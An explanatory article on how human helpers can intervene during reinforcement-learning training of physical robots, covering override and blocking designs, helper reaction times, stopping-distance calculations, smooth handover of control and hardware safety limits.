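# Human intervention in the training of reinforcement-learning robots: how a helper can make training safer, and when the helper cannot fix the robot's behaviour

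## How a robot learns by trial and error, and where a human helper steps in

Human intervention in robot reinforcement learning means that a person, the helper, watches a robot while it learns a task and takes control when it behaves badly, usually with a joystick or a similar device. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error, in which the robot tries actions, a program scores the results, and training shifts the robot towards actions that lead to high scores. Some errors are harmless, but the helper is there to prevent those that would damage the robot or its surroundings or hurt a bystander. Each takeover can also leave a record of what a person did in a situation that the robot was handling badly, and the robot can learn from that record. Safety during training and good behaviour after the helper has gone need to be judged separately, because neither guarantees the other.

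### Boxes in a walled room

Miras, Mocanu and Eiben (2023), in *Hu-bot*, trained a small two-wheeled robot called Robobo to find seven green boxes in a square, walled arena. The task has few parts, which makes it a convenient running example. At each step the control program receives the state, which consists of 14 numbers. Eight are readings from proximity sensors, and six are computed from a camera picture, such as the share of green pixels. The program then outputs an action, which is a speed for each wheel, and the robot drives at those speeds for 400 milliseconds. An attempt at the task, called an episode, ends when the robot has come close to all seven boxes or has used up 200 steps.

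The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action. In this robot the policy is a neural network, and nobody writes it by hand. The designers do write the reward, a number that the program computes after every step: 100 when the robot reaches a box, a small positive amount when there is green in the picture, and −0.1 when there is no green.

The robot is trained to get a high return, which is the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ once for every step of delay: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Miras and colleagues set γ to 0.99. Suppose the robot faces a corner with no box in view. If it spends ten steps getting away, at −0.1 each, and reaches a box on the eleventh, the return is about 89.5 (leaving out the small rewards for green in the picture). If it pushes against the wall for all 200 steps, the return is about −8.7. The first ten rewards are the same in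 both cases, so the robot cannot tell which course is better from immediate rewards alone.

A second neural network, the critic, deals with this delay. It estimates Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, set out how the two networks train together. After each step the program saves a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state, (s, a, r, s′), in a store called the replay buffer. It then draws a random batch of old records and computes an error for each:

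δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here a′ is an action that the current policy would choose in the next state. Suppose the critic's estimate is 40 for turning left in the corner and 50 for the position after the turn, and the reward for turning left is −0.1. Then δ = −0.1 + 0.99 × 50 − 40 = 9.4, so the program raises its estimate for turning left. Another update adjusts the policy towards actions with higher estimates from the critic. Over thousands of updates, the effect of a reward spreads backwards from the step that earned it to the steps that led there.

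A robot can't learn by trial and error if it only repeats what it already does. It also has to explore, which means trying actions other than the one that currently looks best. For wheel speeds, the usual method is to add random noise to the policy's output. When the robot chooses from a short list of actions, a common rule is to take a random one with some small probability ε and the best-looking one otherwise.

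The error formula uses the record (s, a, r, s′), which does not include who chose a. The action could have come from the current policy, an older version of it, random noise or a person using a joystick; only a′ has to come from the current policy. Methods with this property are called off-policy, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, explicitly includes human demonstrations among the actions they can learn from. The helper's actions can therefore go into the same buffer as the robot's own. In the basic procedure, however, the helper's action affects the policy only through the critic's estimates, and the policy shifts towards that action if the critic comes to rate it highly. Vernade and colleagues also warn that the standard algorithms of this family are not guaranteed to find a good policy, and that the critic's estimates can diverge.

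### Why trial and error is a safety problem

Now take away one wall of the arena and put an open stairwell there. Until the robot has fallen, nothing in the buffer marks the edge as different from the rest of the floor. If a green box stands on the far side, the critic may well give a high value to driving straight at it. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, put the general point this way: without prior knowledge, a learner of this kind avoids a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action, or a similar one, and has learned from the result. (They mean model-free learners, which do not build a predictive model of their surroundings. A learner with a good model could in principle foresee the fall.)

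Designers can add a large penalty for falling to the reward, but the critic receives it only after the robot has fallen. Vernade and colleagues observe more generally that a robot may violate safety requirements during training even when designers encode them in the reward, because the algorithm is designed to find a good final policy, regardless of performance along the way. Exploration adds to the risk. With ten available actions and ε at 0.1, the robot takes every action, including the one the critic rates worst, on average at least once in a hundred visits to a state. Designers can shrink ε as training goes on, but the early falls will already have happened.

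The robot could instead make its mistakes in a simulator, or start from a policy that copies a careful human driver, but Saunders and colleagues regard neither as sufficient. Simulated experience has to carry over to the real world, and people can't be simulated accurately for many tasks, often the ones where safety matters most. A copied policy is much safer than a random one, but it can deviate from the human's behaviour, and later trial and error can bring dangerous behaviour back. In *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors*, Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023) review several mathematical methods that restrict a robot to safe actions. They find that these methods tend to need something the designer may not have, such as an accurate model of the robot, a safe policy to begin from or a set of states already known to be safe.

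In 2017 Saunders and colleagues concluded that human oversight was the only way to avoid all accidents in complex real-world settings. That claim is too strong today, because a growing number of methods offer safety guarantees. But when the assumptions behind those guarantees fail, a person who can see a hazard such as a stairwell still has knowledge that the robot lacks.

### Overriding, blocking and stopping

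An intervention is any stretch of training in which the helper changes what the robot does. The most common form is the override, in which the helper's command replaces the policy's command. In *Res-HIL* (2026), a system for training robot hands, the operator can replace the policy's action at any moment and lets go once the robot is back in a state from which it can recover. Rosenstein and Barto (2002), in *Supervised Learning Combined with an Actor-Critic Architecture*, had earlier written down a more general arrangement, in which the robot carries out a weighted mixture:

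a = k(a_A + a_E) + (1 − k)a_S

The policy supplies a_A, exploration adds a_E, and the supervisor supplies a_S. The robot has full control at k = 1, the supervisor overrides it at k = 0, and they share control at values in between.

Blocking happens earlier, before the policy's chosen action reaches the motors. The helper sees that action, and a safe one is sent instead. This requires a delay between choosing an action and executing it. The Robobo helper has no such delay and sees each action only when the robot is already moving.

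An emergency stop halts the machine without choosing its next action. This helps when an arm is pressing into a table, but does little for a robot already tipping over the edge of a stair. Some devices let the operator both stop and steer the robot. In *PAKT* (2026), holding down a button pauses the policy, and the operator then guides the arm by hand or with an input device. The controller also resets its target to the arm's measured position, which reduces the jolt at the handover but sets no formal limit on the force the arm may exert.

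A helper may step in because the robot's behaviour is undesired or because it is unsafe. Undesired behaviour is anything the helper judges the robot should not do, such as the Robobo spinning uselessly or getting stuck at a wall. Unsafe behaviour risks a catastrophe, which is an outcome the helper considers unacceptable even once, at any stage of training. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a learning car, which may drive slowly but may not hit a pedestrian. Whether behaviour is unsafe also depends on the setting, since a pointless spin wastes time in an empty arena but could injure a person nearby in a warehouse. An average improvement is a real success for undesired behaviour, but the target for catastrophes is zero. A study in which nothing could come to harm supports a claim about safety only by analogy.

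### From guardians to joysticks

The idea of a protective supervisor is older than today's deep networks. Before 2002, Benbrahim and Franklin used pre-trained controllers, which they called guardians, to modify the commands sent to a learning two-legged robot whenever those commands broke a constraint. Rosenstein and Barto then gave the role to a person, who used a mouse to make occasional corrections to a simulated arm as it learned to insert a peg. They warned that the supervisor's input could quickly undo what reinforcement learning had achieved. Saunders and colleagues tried blocking in Atari video games in 2017. In 2019, Kelly and colleagues published HG-DAgger, a method of imitation learning (copying a person's actions, without a reward) in which the human decides when to take over. *OHP-RL* (2026) credits it with reducing the expert's workload while still collecting corrections where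 the robot goes wrong. Miras and colleagues brought joystick help to a freely moving robot in 2023. HIL-SERL, which Luo and colleagues published in 2025, combined demonstrations with live corrections and trained real robot arms in hours. Some of the newest work reduces the helper's role. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second learning program decides when and how to correct the robot, and human takeover remains as a backstop.

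### What a takeover can achieve

In the stairwell example, the helper pulls the joystick back as the robot rolls towards the edge. This can prevent the fall, show the robot a better action (reversing and turning away), and signal that its behaviour just before the takeover was bad. Any of these can succeed while another fails.

If the program saves nothing while the helper is driving, the rescue protects the robot but adds nothing to its training, and the policy may steer it towards the stairs again in the next episode. If the helper reacts too late, the robot falls, but the program can record the fall with a large penalty, which gives the critic an example of what happens when the robot goes over the edge. The helper might also save the robot by reversing hard into a wall, which is a poor example for the policy to copy.

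Human helpers often make poor corrections. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with controlling robots remotely supervised three simulated tasks, and the researchers used a reference estimate of long-run value to compare each human action with the robot's. The human action was better in 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections. In the rest, a program that treated the correction as the right answer would have learned something no better than what the robot was already doing. These helpers mostly stepped in when the robot stalled, so the figures are weak evidence of how well people avert accidents. They are, however, evidence against assuming that a correction is a good example because a human made it. *ROVE* (2026), which concerns humanoid robots, also treats human corrections as mixed in quality.

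The signal avoids this weakness because the helper's driving need not be near-optimal. *UniIntervene++* describes a method called RLIF, which gives the robot a negative reward when an intervention starts. At the stairwell, this penalty lowers the critic's estimate for the last move before the takeover, and later updates pass part of this reduction back to earlier moves. But the signal only marks what was wrong, so the robot still has to find out whether to turn left or right. The signal also depends on the helper's judgement. If a nervous helper takes over when the robot was about to turn by itself, the robot is penalised for good behaviour. Gu and colleagues note that existing methods often neglect the possibility that people give wrong safety signals.

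Designs differ in which functions they use. In the Atari study, the agent received a penalty when the human blocked its proposed action, but the human's substitute action was not used for training. In the joystick study, the program stored the helper's actions as training examples and discarded the actions the policy had proposed at those steps.

### Safe training and a safe finished policy

Training is safe if no catastrophe happens while the robot learns, and a finished policy is safe if none happens when it acts alone. A robot could fall down a thousand simulated staircases without physical damage and learn to avoid real ones. It is more worrying when training is safe but the finished policy is not. If a helper catches the robot at the edge every time, no accidents happen during training, but the policy may still send the robot toward the stairs in every episode.

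Saunders and colleagues observed a version of this in the game Pong. Their program had mastered the game under constant blocking, with a penalty for every blocked move, but it still attempted a forbidden move about once in a hundred episodes. The attempts stopped when the researchers froze the learning and removed the randomness from the policy's choices. This suggests that the main cause was continued learning and the forgetting that comes with it. A frozen policy may therefore be safer than one that goes on training, at least in a game as simple as Pong. Because the guard kept the number of catastrophes at zero throughout the supervised run, the researchers could detect the problem only by counting the moves it blocked.

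## Deciding whether a person can stop the harm in time

Saunders and colleagues made it easy for a person to block moves in Pong. They chose a danger that anyone could recognise, a paddle nearing the bottom of the screen, and slowed the game until a person could keep up. Nobody can slow down a robot's fall, so before training starts someone has to go through the possible catastrophes and check that the helper can see each one coming, will recognise it, has an action that averts it, and can take that action in time. The helper can prevent the accident only if all four conditions hold.

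### Seeing the danger and knowing what to do

Miras and colleagues instructed their helper to watch the robot's own camera picture as well as a view of the whole arena, so that corrections would be based on things the robot could perceive. Watching the camera picture is sensible for teaching, but the wider view matters more for safety because Robobo's camera points forwards and can't show a stairwell behind it.

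Recognising a mistake can be hard even with a good view. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, asked 27 people to supervise a simulated tracked robot as it explored four tunnel systems. Everyone watched the same recorded runs and could step in once per run by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to. In one run, the robot reached a junction and took a long passage it had already explored, although a short unexplored one was open. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this. The robot was still moving, and novices in particular relied on obvious signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping.

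Even a helper who recognises trouble may not know how to fix it. In another of the tunnels, novices and people with intermediate experience directed the robot into a narrow passage without realising how difficult it was. When the researchers ran the simulations forward from each waypoint, the area the robot covered after a novice's help did not differ significantly from the area it covered alone. Novices nevertheless rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, slightly above the experienced operators' 6.8. The experienced group had only five members, and the researchers measured area covered rather than harm prevented. Still, confidence looks like a poor basis for choosing a helper.

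People sometimes fail to think of the right action in time. Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, put 32 drivers in a simulated car that braked hard for no reason while a truck followed behind. The drivers could override the braking by pressing the accelerator, but 25 of them failed to do so, even though half of the 32 had received an information sheet about the system beforehand. A joystick that needs an unusual movement in an emergency risks the same failure, so helpers should practise that movement as well as ordinary driving.

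### When the decisive error comes early

Even a skilled helper can prevent an accident only if there is still time to act when the danger becomes visible. Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe locally avoidable if a change of course just beforehand would prevent it. For example, if a slow robot is rolling towards the top of a staircase, reversing its wheels will prevent a fall unless it is already very close to the edge. The helper can know this without understanding the robot's task.

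Suppose the robot sets off down a ramp too slippery for its brakes to hold it. Halfway down, a glass door comes into view at the bottom, and by then no command can stop the robot. The decisive error was entering the ramp, when nothing looked wrong. Saunders and colleagues give a milder example from Pong, where an agent about to lose a point often cannot save it because the critical error came hundreds of frames earlier. To prevent this kind of catastrophe, the helper has to understand the surroundings well enough to keep the robot off the ramp. The Atari experiments included only locally avoidable catastrophes, which can be prevented just before they happen, so their successes are not evidence that a helper can prevent catastrophes that require much earlier intervention.

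Many accidents fall in between. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) describes a robot that drifts off its path long before it reaches a tree. The helper can still prevent the crash at the last moment, but has less time to do so, and the late correction teaches the robot to avoid trees but not to stay on its path. Zhu and colleagues also had people supervise simulated cars in traffic, and they sometimes took over too late to prevent a crash. In some cases the supervisor simply reacted too slowly. In others the supervisor could see the car slowly going wrong and may have waited to see whether it would recover.

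### The time condition

If a catastrophe is locally avoidable and the helper knows the remedy, the helper succeeds only if

noticing and deciding + transmission delay + wait for the running command to end + stopping time < time to harm

The transmission delay includes the time the picture takes to reach the helper and the time the command takes to reach the robot. The wait occurs when a robot finishes one command before it accepts another. If each action lasts 400 milliseconds, as Robobo's do, a joystick command that arrives just after an action begins could wait almost that long.

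Take a robot travelling at 0.5 m/s towards an obstacle 0.6 m away. The helper needs 0.8 s to notice and decide, the link adds 0.1 s, and the running command has 0.4 s left. During these 1.3 s the robot travels 0.65 m, so it hits the obstacle before the brakes come on. Even on a clear floor it would need more room than that. The full stopping distance is

d = v(t₁ + t₂ + t₃) + v²/2a

where v is the speed, a is the braking deceleration, and the three times are those just given. With braking at 1 m/s², the second term adds 0.125 m, for a total of 0.775 m. In terms of time, braking takes 0.5 s, so the left side of the condition comes to 1.8 s and the right side to only 1.2 s. (Counting the whole stopping time is slightly cautious, because the robot covers less ground as it slows. The distance formula gives the exact answer.)

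The table compares some possible changes. An earlier warning lets the person start responding before the robot reaches the 0.6 m mark, and the table includes only the distance the robot travels after that mark.

| Change | Distance to stop | Result with the obstacle at 0.6 m |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.775 m | Hits |
| No transmission delay | 0.725 m | Hits |
| Brakes twice as strong | 0.713 m | Hits |
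| Commands of 0.1 s instead of 0.4 s | 0.625 m | Hits |
| Warning 0.5 s earlier | 0.525 m | Stops 7.5 cm short |
| Half the speed | 0.356 m | Stops 24 cm short |
| Warning 1 s earlier | 0.275 m | Stops 32.5 cm short |

Lowering the speed is the most dependable of these changes because it shortens the distance covered during every delay, and the braking distance falls with the square of the speed. Any speed below 0.4 m/s would be enough here. Shorter commands help, but alone they leave the robot 2.5 cm short of the room it needs. A warning that comes more than about 0.84 s earlier helps more than halving the speed, if something can supply it.

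One way to supply it is to show the helper what the robot is about to do. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026; a different team from the tunnel study's) use a headset to display a robot arm's predicted path overlaid on the real workspace. The preview covers the next 30 actions, or 1.5 s, and refreshes every 0.5 s. In a cooking task, the operator took over when the preview showed the gripper heading for the pot before it had picked up the carrot. The main results cover task success and unnecessary recovery movements, so the benefit for accident prevention is still an inference. The preview also doesn't warn the helper that a person is about to step into the robot's path.

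### How long people take to step in

A helper would probably take longer than the 0.8 s in the example. Most measurements come from partly automated cars, where a driver has to take back control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on these takeovers. It defines takeover time as the time from the car's request for help to the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees. One analysis in the review, of 520 cases, found mean times from 0.69 to 19.79 s, with an average of 2.72 s. Four car manufacturers reported 1,143 takeovers, with mean times from 0.83 to 3.10 s. In one experiment, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 s on a quiet road and 3.52 s on a crowded one.

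These are averages, and Liang and colleagues warn against designing for the average driver. The distributions have a long tail, so a fair number of people need much more time than the mean. This matters even more for catastrophes, where the target is zero. If a helper is quick enough in 99 out of 100 dangerous moments, a training run with 500 such moments will still produce about five accidents.

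It is also easier to respond to a car's alarm than to notice, without one, that a robot is about to make a mistake. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) tested a situation closer to the helper's in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*. Participants in a simulator supervised an automated car on a bend. In each trial a steering fault made the car drift, sometimes slowly and sometimes fast, and the driver had to notice this and pull a paddle to take over. For every extra second before the car would leave the road, drivers took about 0.64 s longer to respond, so the safety margin grew by only about 0.36 s. Their model implies that drivers with 4.7 s available would respond after about 2.7 s on average.

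This weakens the case for slowing the robot down but does not overturn it. Halving the speed in the worked example raises the time to harm from 1.2 to 2.4 s. If the helper also used up 64 per cent of the extra time, noticing and deciding would take nearly 1.6 s, and the robot would need about 0.55 m to stop. It would still stop before the obstacle, but with 5 cm to spare instead of 24 cm. The exact figure may well differ for a slow robot, but a team should expect to lose part of the time gained by slowing down.

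Choosing a quick helper does not remove the problem, because the same person's responses vary. Mole and colleagues attributed about 61 per cent of the variation in safety margin to differences between responses by the same person, and only about 35 per cent to differences between people. Listening for target letters, which required no looking, reduced the margin by about 0.1 s and made the steering correction about 12 per cent weaker. The drivers went off the road in only 0.25 per cent of trials, but each trial lasted 15 s and contained a fault, so they had reason to stay alert. For plausible failures on real roads, the model predicts high rates of unsafe outcomes.

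Paula and colleagues saw a worse result when the automation had worked without a problem for longer. In their other test, it steered correctly for 8.7 km and then let the car run wide in a curve, with another vehicle coming the other way. None of the 31 drivers using the automation kept the car in its lane. All of them said they did not realise they had to act until the car was close to the centre line or crossing it. They took 1.18 to 1.74 s to react by steering, whereas drivers who are already steering by hand typically take 0.6 to 1.2 s in an urgent surprise. They were slower partly because they had to put their hands back on the wheel. A helper who leaves the joystick on the table can expect a similar delay.

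### Delay between the joystick and the robot

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested transmission delay with a simulated mobile robot in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*. Ten people drove the robot along a set route with a joystick, with their commands delayed by 0 to 500 ms in steps of 100 ms. As the delay grew, the drivers slowed down and strayed further from the route. Both effects first became significant between 200 and 300 ms. Brain recordings changed at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 ms, which Chen and colleagues interpret as a sign of greater mental load. With only ten participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small loss of accuracy at shorter delays.

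A delay therefore makes the helper's steering less accurate and lets the robot travel farther before it starts to brake. At 0.5 m/s, a 300 ms delay adds 0.15 m. The drivers in this experiment could compensate by going slowly, but a helper who takes over in an emergency has to start at whatever speed the robot is already moving. Chen and colleagues suggest a maximum allowable delay of 400 ms. That is too long for emergency takeovers, because 400 ms is the delay beyond which drivers did not slow down any further, and their accuracy had begun to fall at delays well below 400 ms.

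### How far the driving figures apply to robots

The general patterns from driving probably carry over to robots. People who supervise a machine are likely to vary in response time from one moment to the next, to respond later when a hazard develops slowly, and to lose time if their hands are not on the controls. The absolute times transfer much less well. A driver in a real car can feel it swerve and has years of practice with the wheel, while a remote helper may have only a picture and a joystick they have just learned to use. On the other hand, many of the drivers in takeover studies were reading or talking on the phone when they had to take over, whereas the helper's only job is to watch. Liang and colleagues point out that even in driving research, response times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators.

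In the tunnel study, experienced operators stepped in later than novices because they gave the robot time to recover on its own. This worked well when the robot was only stuck, but near a staircase the same delay could leave no time to intervene. A team therefore needs to time its own helpers on its own equipment, using staged hazards such as a foam block in place of a person.

### A short decision procedure

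For each catastrophe on the list:

1. Find the last moment at which a different action would still prevent it. If nothing looks wrong to the helper at that moment, do not rely on the helper. Close off the dangerous place, or train in a simulator that includes the hazard.
2. If the danger is visible early enough, stage it harmlessly and time the helper repeatedly with the real controls. Put the slow responses into the time condition, together with the longest transmission delay and the longest wait for a command to end.
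3. If the condition holds with room to spare, rely on the helper for this catastrophe, but only while that person remains attentive, since attention fades over long watches.
4. If the condition fails, lower the robot's speed limit and time the helper again at the new speed. Add an earlier warning if possible, but check that people act on it, because they may dismiss a very early one as a false alarm.
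5. If the robot would then be too slow to learn the task, train it in simulation, provided that the simulator can reproduce the hazard. If it cannot, as is often the case with people, require an automatic safeguard before the robot moves at all. In the worked example, a proximity sensor that triggered the brakes within 0.05 s would stop the robot in 0.15 m.

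## Building the override

A helper who meets the time condition still needs a command that does what they intended. This depends on the input device, how hand movements become robot movements, and how the program passes control between the policy and the person.

### The input device

The choice of device depends mainly on how many movements the helper has to control at once. Robobo has two wheels, so a joystick with one stick per wheel is enough. An arm needs three numbers for the gripper's position, three for its orientation, and one for opening and closing it. Many laboratories use a SpaceMouse, a knob on a fixed base that senses pushes along three axes and twists around them.

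In its simulated tasks, *Q-OIL* deliberately left some of the SpaceMouse's controls unused to make timely and consistent interventions easier. Helpers could move the gripper along three axes and open or close it, but could not turn it. Someone who pushes the knob sideways in a hurry will probably twist it a little as well. With all six axes active, that twist would tilt the gripper, and the helper would have to undo the tilt while the original mistake was still unfolding. With rotation switched off, the twist does nothing. All the helpers in these tasks had the same four controls, so the study does not show how much time the restriction saves.

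Fewer dimensions can also make learning faster. *Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2024), a set of simulated tasks in which a robot works beside a person, used the same four dimensions. A policy that controlled each joint separately performed about as well but needed significantly more training steps. However, a four-dimensional interface can't correct a tilt, which doesn't matter much for dropping a pen into a bowl but rules out pouring.

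For a pouring task with two arms, the *Q-OIL* team used leader arms, a second pair of arms that the helper moves by hand and the robot copies. For robot hands, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hand-in-the-Loop* that joysticks and SpaceMouse devices have too few dimensions for corrections that involve several fingers. Their two-armed robot has 56 degrees of freedom, including 21 in each hand. The operator wears gloves that track the fingers, with a virtual-reality controller on the back of each glove to track the wrist, and presses a foot pedal to start an intervention.

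### From hand movement to robot movement

A SpaceMouse normally controls changes in position. If p is the gripper's position, u the push on the knob and g a scaling factor, each command gives

p_next = p + g·u

When the helper lets go, the knob springs back to its centre, so u becomes zero and the gripper stays where it is. g limits how quickly the helper can move the robot out of danger. At ten commands a second and at most 1 cm per command, lifting the gripper 5 cm clear of an obstacle takes at least half a second.

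Gloves and leader arms usually control position directly, so p_next = h, where h is the position of the helper's hand converted to the robot's dimensions. This is quicker for large movements, but if h and p differ at takeover, the robot's target position jumps from p to h.

The program also has to define directions such as "left". In HIL-SERL, as Luo, Xu and colleagues first described it in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the policy's actions are relative to the gripper's current orientation. This lets a skill carry over when the target moves. But it would confuse a helper watching through a fixed camera, because the same push on the knob would move the gripper in a different direction after the gripper turned. The program can accept pushes relative to the camera picture and convert them to the policy's convention before sending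 and storing them.

### Whose command the robot follows

In both *Q-OIL* and HIL-SERL, the policy controls the robot by default, and the operator can override it with a SpaceMouse. Li and colleagues provide a full takeover mode, in which the operator's commands take precedence, and a copilot mode, in which the program adds the operator's small wrist movements to the policy's commands. In their imitation-learning experiments, copilot corrections were generally better training data.

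Adding the helper's command to the policy's works poorly in emergencies. If the policy commands 0.5 m/s towards the stairs and the helper commands −0.3 m/s, the robot still rolls towards them at 0.2 m/s. For anything on the list of catastrophes, the helper's command should replace the policy's.

The program can treat any push beyond a small threshold as the start of an override. This is fast, but a drifting sensor or a knock on the table can then trigger an override, and a helper who pauses mid-correction may unintentionally give up control. A pedal or button makes these accidents less likely but gives the helper another movement to remember under pressure.

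Many recent policies plan a batch of movements at a time, which complicates handing control to the helper and back. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot with two human-like hands, whose policy carries out 25 movements, at 30 per second, before it takes in new camera pictures. An override that waited for such a batch to finish could be delayed by up to 0.83 s, most of the 1.2 s available in the earlier braking example. The override therefore has to interrupt the batch. When the helper lets go, the program should discard the remaining movements, because the policy planned them for a position that the robot has since left.

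### The jump at takeover

Handing control to a human can take several steps and two people, as it does for the humanoid robot in *ROVE*. A supervisor pauses the policy when they see a failure coming. An operator, whose body movements the robot will copy, looks through a virtual-reality headset and matches the robot's pose as closely as possible. The supervisor then switches control to the operator, and a filter smooths out the remaining difference between the two poses.

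Even highly skilled operators often began hesitantly, pulling a hand back or taking time to get used to the robot's posture. The researchers call this the adaptation stage, and it can waste time and spoil the training data. When they labelled it as part of the recovery, the trained robot wiped a whiteboard successfully in 50 per cent of trials, compared with 65 per cent when they did not and kept the other settings the same. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the difference is only three trials. The procedure also requires a robot that can safely wait, so it is better suited to collecting corrections than to preventing fast accidents.

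Without such precautions, the robot jumps to the operator's position when the operator takes over. If a robot finger is bent 60° around a drill while the operator's finger is bent 20°, the robot's finger opens by 40° and may let go of the drill. Li and colleagues tested direct switching with a drill and a bread clip, and found that it often made the robot drop the tool or release the drill's trigger.

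Their solution transfers only the movement that the operator makes after takeover, which begins at time t₀. If v_R describes the position of a robot fingertip relative to the wrist and v_H the same for the operator, scaled to the robot's hand, the program looks for joint angles that make

v_R(t) − v_R(t₀) ≈ v_H(t) − v_H(t₀)

At t₀ both sides are zero, so the robot's hand stays still until the operator's hand moves. This reduced the jump in the commands to the robot's hand by 99.8 per cent for the bread clip and about 99 per cent for the drill, and the robot kept its grip in nearly all trials.

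If the override copied only changes in the operator's hand, a robot whose thumb and finger were 1 cm further apart than the operator's at takeover would still have them 1 cm apart when the operator's touched. Li and colleagues therefore add a term that draws the robot's fingertips together when the operator pinches. In a separate test that began with the operator already in control, there was one grasp failure in ten trials, compared with eight in ten trials with ordinary position control. But operators pressed the drill's trigger in only eight of ten trials, compared with all ten with position control, because they needed time to get used to the new mapping.

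Zhu and colleagues keep position control, so that demonstrations, corrections and the policy's own outputs all use the same kind of command. They deal with the mismatch in three steps. The operator first picks a moment from the last 5 s and the robot returns to its pose at that moment, before the error had grown. A display then shows the operator's pose beside the robot's to help with alignment. Finally, the program blends the two hand commands over 2 s:

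command = (1 − α) × last command before takeover + α × operator's command, where α = s/2 for the first 2 s and 1 afterwards

Here s is the number of seconds since takeover. If the operator kept still, the finger in the drill example would go from 60° to 50° after half a second and to 40° after a full second. The robot succeeded in all 20 trials of each of five tasks, but that result reflects the whole training procedure, so it does not measure how much the smooth handover helped.

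Both the blend and the return to an earlier pose have limits as safety measures. One second into the blend, the operator has only half of the control over the fingers. If the hand is crushing something, this delay could matter more than a smooth start. Returning the robot to an earlier pose does not return the object it was handling, so Zhu and colleagues left out human corrections in a task where the hand rotates a marker between its fingers.

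Leader arms prevent most of the mismatch. While the *Q-OIL* policy controlled the robot, the leader arms mirrored the robot's movements, so h was already close to p when the helper took hold of them. The helper did not need a separate alignment step or a slow blend. Because these arms move by themselves for much of the session, the team also has to protect the helper from them.

A joystick for a wheeled robot has no position to match, but it can still cause a sudden change in velocity. Going from 0.5 m/s forwards to 0.5 m/s backwards in one command may make the robot skid or tip. Limiting acceleration prevents this, but the limit should still let the robot brake as hard as it safely can.

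### When nobody is in command

The helper may let go halfway through a correction, the wireless link may drop, or the program may crash. If the motors keep following the last speed command, the robot drives on. A common remedy is a watchdog, a timer that stops the robot when no new command has arrived for a set time. With a limit of 0.2 s, a robot moving at 0.5 m/s and braking at 1 m/s² would travel 22.5 cm after its last command.

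Stopping can be unsafe, since a robot on a slope may roll and an arm that holds its position may keep pressing against whatever it has hit. Before each small movement, Thumm and colleagues' safety program plans a failsafe path that brings the robot to a complete stop. The robot may make the movement only if the program can verify that the movement, followed by the failsafe path, is safe given everywhere the person could reach in that time. If the check fails, the robot follows the last failsafe path that passed. The guarantee depends on knowing where the person is and how fast they are moving. Their simulator supplies this information, but a real camera can miss someone.

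### Limits underneath the helper

Some protection has to work even when the helper does nothing or does the wrong thing. The simplest is a bounded workspace. In *Q-OIL*, the control program clips every commanded motion to a box around the work area, which keeps the gripper away from walls and equipment outside the box. The box does not protect a hand that reaches into it, and limiting only the gripper's position would not stop the robot's elbow from swinging outside the box.

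Limits on commanded motion protect against sudden jerks, whether they come from exploration noise, a faulty policy or a startled helper. During reinforcement learning, Zhu and colleagues bound the size of the learned adjustments and keep the hand commands within the range seen in earlier data. They also allow no joint command to change by more than 10° per control step. At 30 steps a second, this last limit still permits 300° a second, which would move a point half a metre from the joint at about 2.6 m/s. The limit smooths the motion, but protecting a person nearby would require a much lower speed limit.

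Compliant control limits the force of sustained contact. HIL-SERL uses an impedance controller for tasks that involve contact, which makes the arm behave as if a spring and a damper connected it to its target:

F = K(x_target − x) + D(v_target − v)

K is the stiffness of the spring and D is the strength of the damping. If K is 1,000 N/m and the policy sets a target 10 cm below a table top, the arm will press on the table with 100 N, roughly the weight of 10 kg. Luo and colleagues also limit the target. If the controller never lets the target get more than 1 cm ahead of the arm, the steady force in this example can't exceed 10 N. *PAKT* resets the target to the arm's actual position at handover for the same reason, so that the spring exerts no force.

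Compliance does not remove the danger of a fast impact, a sharp tool or a dropped load. The spring calculation also does not apply to every task in HIL-SERL, because Luo and colleagues command forces directly for fast movements, such as whipping a block out of a Jenga tower.

An emergency stop is for failures that the other layers miss, including a failure of the control program itself, so it has to work independently of the learning software. A button wired into the robot's own safety circuit still works when the training computer has frozen, unlike one that sends a message to that computer. The team should also check what the robot does when it stops, because an arm without suitable brakes may sag or drop its load when it loses power.

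### Stops, enabling devices and the law

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. The current edition of its first part is ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), and its second part covers complete installations. According to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety firm, the 2025 edition of the second part requires an emergency stop, which ends all hazardous machine functions, and a protective stop, which ends those assigned to a protective device, such as a light barrier that detects a person.

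The standard also gives a default reliability for each kind of stop. A protective stop should reach performance level d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. An emergency stop should reach level c, which allows up to three. Designers may depart from these defaults if they do a more comprehensive risk assessment. A joystick override that runs through an ordinary training computer normally has no such rating, so it should not count as either kind of stop.

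The same table lists the enabling function as conditional, meaning that only some installations need it. An enabling device is usually a three-position switch that permits motion only while a person holds it in the middle position. Letting go or squeezing hard stops the robot, because a frightened person may do either. The robot also stops if a helper standing near it collapses or walks away.

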